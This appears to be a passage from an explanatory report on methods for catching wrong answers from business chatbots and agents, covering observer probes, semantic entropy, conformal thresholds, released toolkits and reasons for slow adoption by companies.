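A company that uses a closed model usually can't see the model's internal activity. To work around this, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, gave the question, documents and finished answer to a separate open model, the observer. The observer generates no text; a probe uses its internal activity to estimate whether the documents support the answer. They trained probes on 15,090 labeled answers from RAGTruth and tested them on another 2,700. Across four observers, AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.89, and each check took 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-center chip.

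When asked directly whether the answer was supported, the same observers scored only 0.42 to 0.73. Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt and did not tune it, so a better one might narrow the gap.

### Do probes work on new material?

Probes do best on material like their training data. Li, Fang and colleagues trained and tested each probe on separate examples from the same dataset. On agents' tool calls, a method called SAPLMA scored 0.86 to 0.93, which is promising for something like the shop's refund agent. But a company would first need labeled examples of its own agent's calls.

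*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that the detectors' performance fell sharply on new data. The table compares these results with those of Rathmayr and colleagues. Both groups trained or tuned their detectors on RAGTruth.

| Detectors | New material | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Rathmayr and colleagues, four probes | HaluEval: question answering | 0.84–0.94 |
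| Rathmayr and colleagues, four probes | HaluEval: dialogue | 0.68–0.80 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues, four probes | HaluEval: summaries | 0.64–0.70 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues, five detectors | SQuAD: reading comprehension | 0.48–0.55 |

Chen and colleagues found that many of the errors in HaluEval's questions are artificial and therefore easier to detect, so the high scores on those questions may not mean much for a business.

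Some detectors may have learned to recognize the task instead of the error. One of RAGTruth's three tasks is to turn structured data into prose, and models make errors on it very often. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flagged every answer to that task and nothing else. It scored 0.71, while some published detectors scored 0.70 to 0.75. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes scored 0.77 to 0.88 within single tasks, so this shortcut explains only a little of their performance.

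Some evidence, however, suggests that probes can work beyond what they were trained on. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that a probe combining several layers carries over to unseen subjects better than probes that read one layer. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained to spot invented details also detected wrong answers in math.

Even on familiar tasks, a probe's threshold may not suit a model that makes fewer errors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made errors in about 10% of their RAGTruth test answers, compared with 35% overall. On those two models' answers, the best probe's F1 at the default threshold fell from 0.76 to about 0.40. The shop's chatbot, which makes errors in 2% of its answers, would need its own threshold.

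### Conformal methods

A conformal method is one way to choose that threshold. It can use scores from semantic entropy, a probe or any other detector.

Suppose the shop collects 99 wrong answers and scores each for suspicion. It wants to miss no more than 10% of future errors, so it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and puts the threshold at the tenth. The chatbot's next wrong answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions around those 99 scores, and only ten of these are below the threshold. In general, if the threshold is the *k*th lowest of *n* scores:

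chance of missing the next error ≤ *k* / (*n* + 1)

If 2% of the shop's answers are wrong, missed errors would make up at most 0.2% of all answers, on average. The share of errors missed depends on the particular set of 99 examples and could easily be between 5% and 16%.

This bound holds however poor the detector is, but no similar bound applies to false alarms. The table shows what would happen if the shop insisted on catching 90% of the 200 errors in its 10,000 daily answers. It assumes the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

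| Detector's AUROC | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 8,820 | 2% |
| 0.76 | About 6,000 | 3% |
| 0.89 | About 3,200 | 5% |

The bound also depends on future errors resembling the 99 examples. If the shop forgets to update a help page and half of next month's errors are confident repetitions of the old policy, semantic entropy could miss all of those repetitions. A conformal threshold would not show that its assumption had failed, so someone would have to keep labeling new answers to find out, as with a model grader.

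### Released code and real use

CVS Health, a US pharmacy and health insurance company, has published one of the more practical toolkits. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that generates answers and gives each one a confidence score from 0 to 1. Developers need only a few lines of code to use it. The software can compare repeated answers, using semantic entropy or simpler measures such as exact matches. It can also use the probabilities of the words in a single answer, ask other models to grade the answer, or combine all of these methods.

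This shows that a large company has invested in the research, but not that the answers its customers receive go through the toolkit. Bouchard and colleagues name no live system that uses it. Bouchard (2025) presented it at a conference for Python programmers as useful in production and promised results from several use cases, but named no live system either. CVS Health may well use it internally.

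Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, has deployed probes for a different purpose. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that detect personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message, and the probe reads that model's internal activity, much as in the observer method. The probe's F1 score was 96%, compared with 51% when the researchers asked the same small model directly. The probe also cost 10 to 500 times less than using larger models with comparable results.

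Goodfire, which sells this kind of technology, wrote the account with Rakuten. The account also reports that a smaller model trained specifically to find personal information matched or beat the probes. More importantly, the probes looked for things that are visible in the message itself, such as a phone number. Nothing in the words "60 days" shows that the policy has changed. Rakuten has shown that a business can run probes at scale, but not that they can find its false answers.

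*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also concerns misuse of a model. It reports that probes cost over 10,000 times less than a language model doing the same classification.

Customers usually can't see how a cloud company's grounding check works inside, so a business could be using a probe without knowing it.

### Which explanations for slow uptake still hold?

Using a closed model was once a good reason not to use probes, which need access to a model's internals. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 17 used closed models. An observer removes this obstacle for errors that contradict the supplied documents. The basic version of semantic entropy never needed internal access, because it only counts answers. Sample code in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) applies a probability-based score to Google's closed Gemini models, though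 not every supplier reveals the probabilities. Where a supplier doesn't, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measuring how uncertain a separate open model is about the same text.

The cost of repeated sampling still matters for cheap, high-volume work. If each of the shop's answers costs one cent to generate, ten extra answers per question would add $1,000 a day for 10,000 questions, before the cost of grouping the answers. A price cut would reduce that bill, but checking an answer would still cost about ten times as much as generating it. The shop could check only 1% of questions for $10 a day, but it would then miss most individual errors.

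Cost is a weaker explanation for agents that save experts' time. Pan and colleagues' interviewees considered running costs negligible next to the pay of doctors or senior engineers. The greater difficulty is that repeating an agent's work can repeat its effects. Software can ask a model about the return policy ten times and compare the answers, but it can't safely let an agent issue ten refunds to see whether they match. It would have to stop the agent before each payment and compare only the planned actions.

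Slower response times explain only part of the lag. Among survey respondents with deployed agents, 66% could accept response times of minutes or more, and only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed answers in real time. Software can also request the repeated answers all at once. Voice assistants are an exception because even a short pause disrupts a conversation, but the observer probes would add less than a fifth of a second.

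A lack of labeled cases remains a serious obstacle. If 2% of the model's answers are wrong, the shop would have to read about 5,000 random answers to find the 99 errors in the conformal example. Training a probe may take thousands of labels, and examples from elsewhere are a poor substitute. Rathmayr and colleagues got much better results from 15,090 examples in the right format than from sets of general questions 7 to 28 times as large, although other differences between the probes explain part of that gap. Most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed didn't even have a test set.

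Rakuten couldn't train on customers' personal data, so it used invented messages instead. The mistakes a chatbot will make next month are much harder to invent than realistic addresses, which are easy to make up.

The results-actionability gap might also discourage teams, since an entropy of 0.90 shows that the chatbot is inconsistent but not why. Some research methods give more guidance. Obeso and colleagues' probe marks the doubtful name or date, and Kim, Gal and colleagues' rewording test helps a team choose a remedy by separating errors that some rewording could fix from persistent ones. In their study, uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the detected errors that rewording could fix, but only 2% to 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors. A team with many persistent errors should therefore work on its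 documents before it adjusts its prompt.

### Research can lag behind practice

Academic tests leave out much of what businesses deal with. Lamba and colleagues note that benchmarks often cover single tasks, such as summarization, and lack outside knowledge to check answers against. Rathmayr and colleagues checked answers from six models, all dating from 2023. All the text was in English, and the longest input was about 2,700 tokens, or roughly 2,000 words. A company whose agent reads hundreds of pages can't assume the results apply.

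Business software also changes constantly. Pan and colleagues found that teams avoided training their own models partly because each upgrade could force them to start again. A probe on the chatbot's own model could also need retraining after each upgrade. An observer can stay the same when the chatbot changes, but its performance can drop if it runs at a different numerical precision from the one used in training. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally did this, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. An engineer could easily make the same mistake while trying to save memory.

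Researchers also don't always measure the errors that matter most to a business. Kim, Gal and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 lead authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. The uncertainty-based detectors they tested gave their highest scores to answers in which the model admitted doubt. Customers can already see that such answers are unreliable, so flagging them adds little.

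For many errors, a simple check is better. The shop can store the current return period in one place and have ordinary code compare every answer with it. This would catch a confident "60 days", which semantic entropy can't, and the alert would show what was wrong. The check needs no labeled examples and costs almost nothing, but it works only for facts the shop has thought to list.

Semantic entropy is more attractive for questions nobody has anticipated, and the shop can test it before investing in it. It could take 50 questions that its chatbot has answered wrongly and 200 that it has answered correctly, and ask each one ten times, which would cost $25 at a cent per answer. If the chatbot repeats the same wrong answer every time for most of the 50, the shop has no reason to invest.

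### Can the lag be put in years?

The clearest evidence of a lag concerns much simpler methods, such as scoring live answers. Researchers recommend this, but in LangChain's survey, fewer than half of the teams with agents in production scored any live answers.

The main evidence that businesses lag behind research on semantic entropy, probes and conformal methods is the lack of reports that they use them. Surveys have rarely asked about these methods by name. Pan and colleagues' survey counted repeated questioning together with model graders, so some respondents may already use a simple method related to semantic entropy. Companies also have little reason to publish details of their checks, especially if these give them an advantage.

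The available dates don't show how long businesses take to start using a research method to catch wrong answers. The first papers on semantic entropy appeared in 2023, and CVS Health's toolkit was public by 2025, about two years later, but releasing code doesn't show that a business used it to catch wrong answers. Researchers introduced linear probes in 2017 and had applied them to false statements by 2023. Rakuten deployed probes in 2025, but for personal information rather than wrong answers. Observer probes for grounding date only from October 2026, so their absence from company reports is not evidence of a lag.
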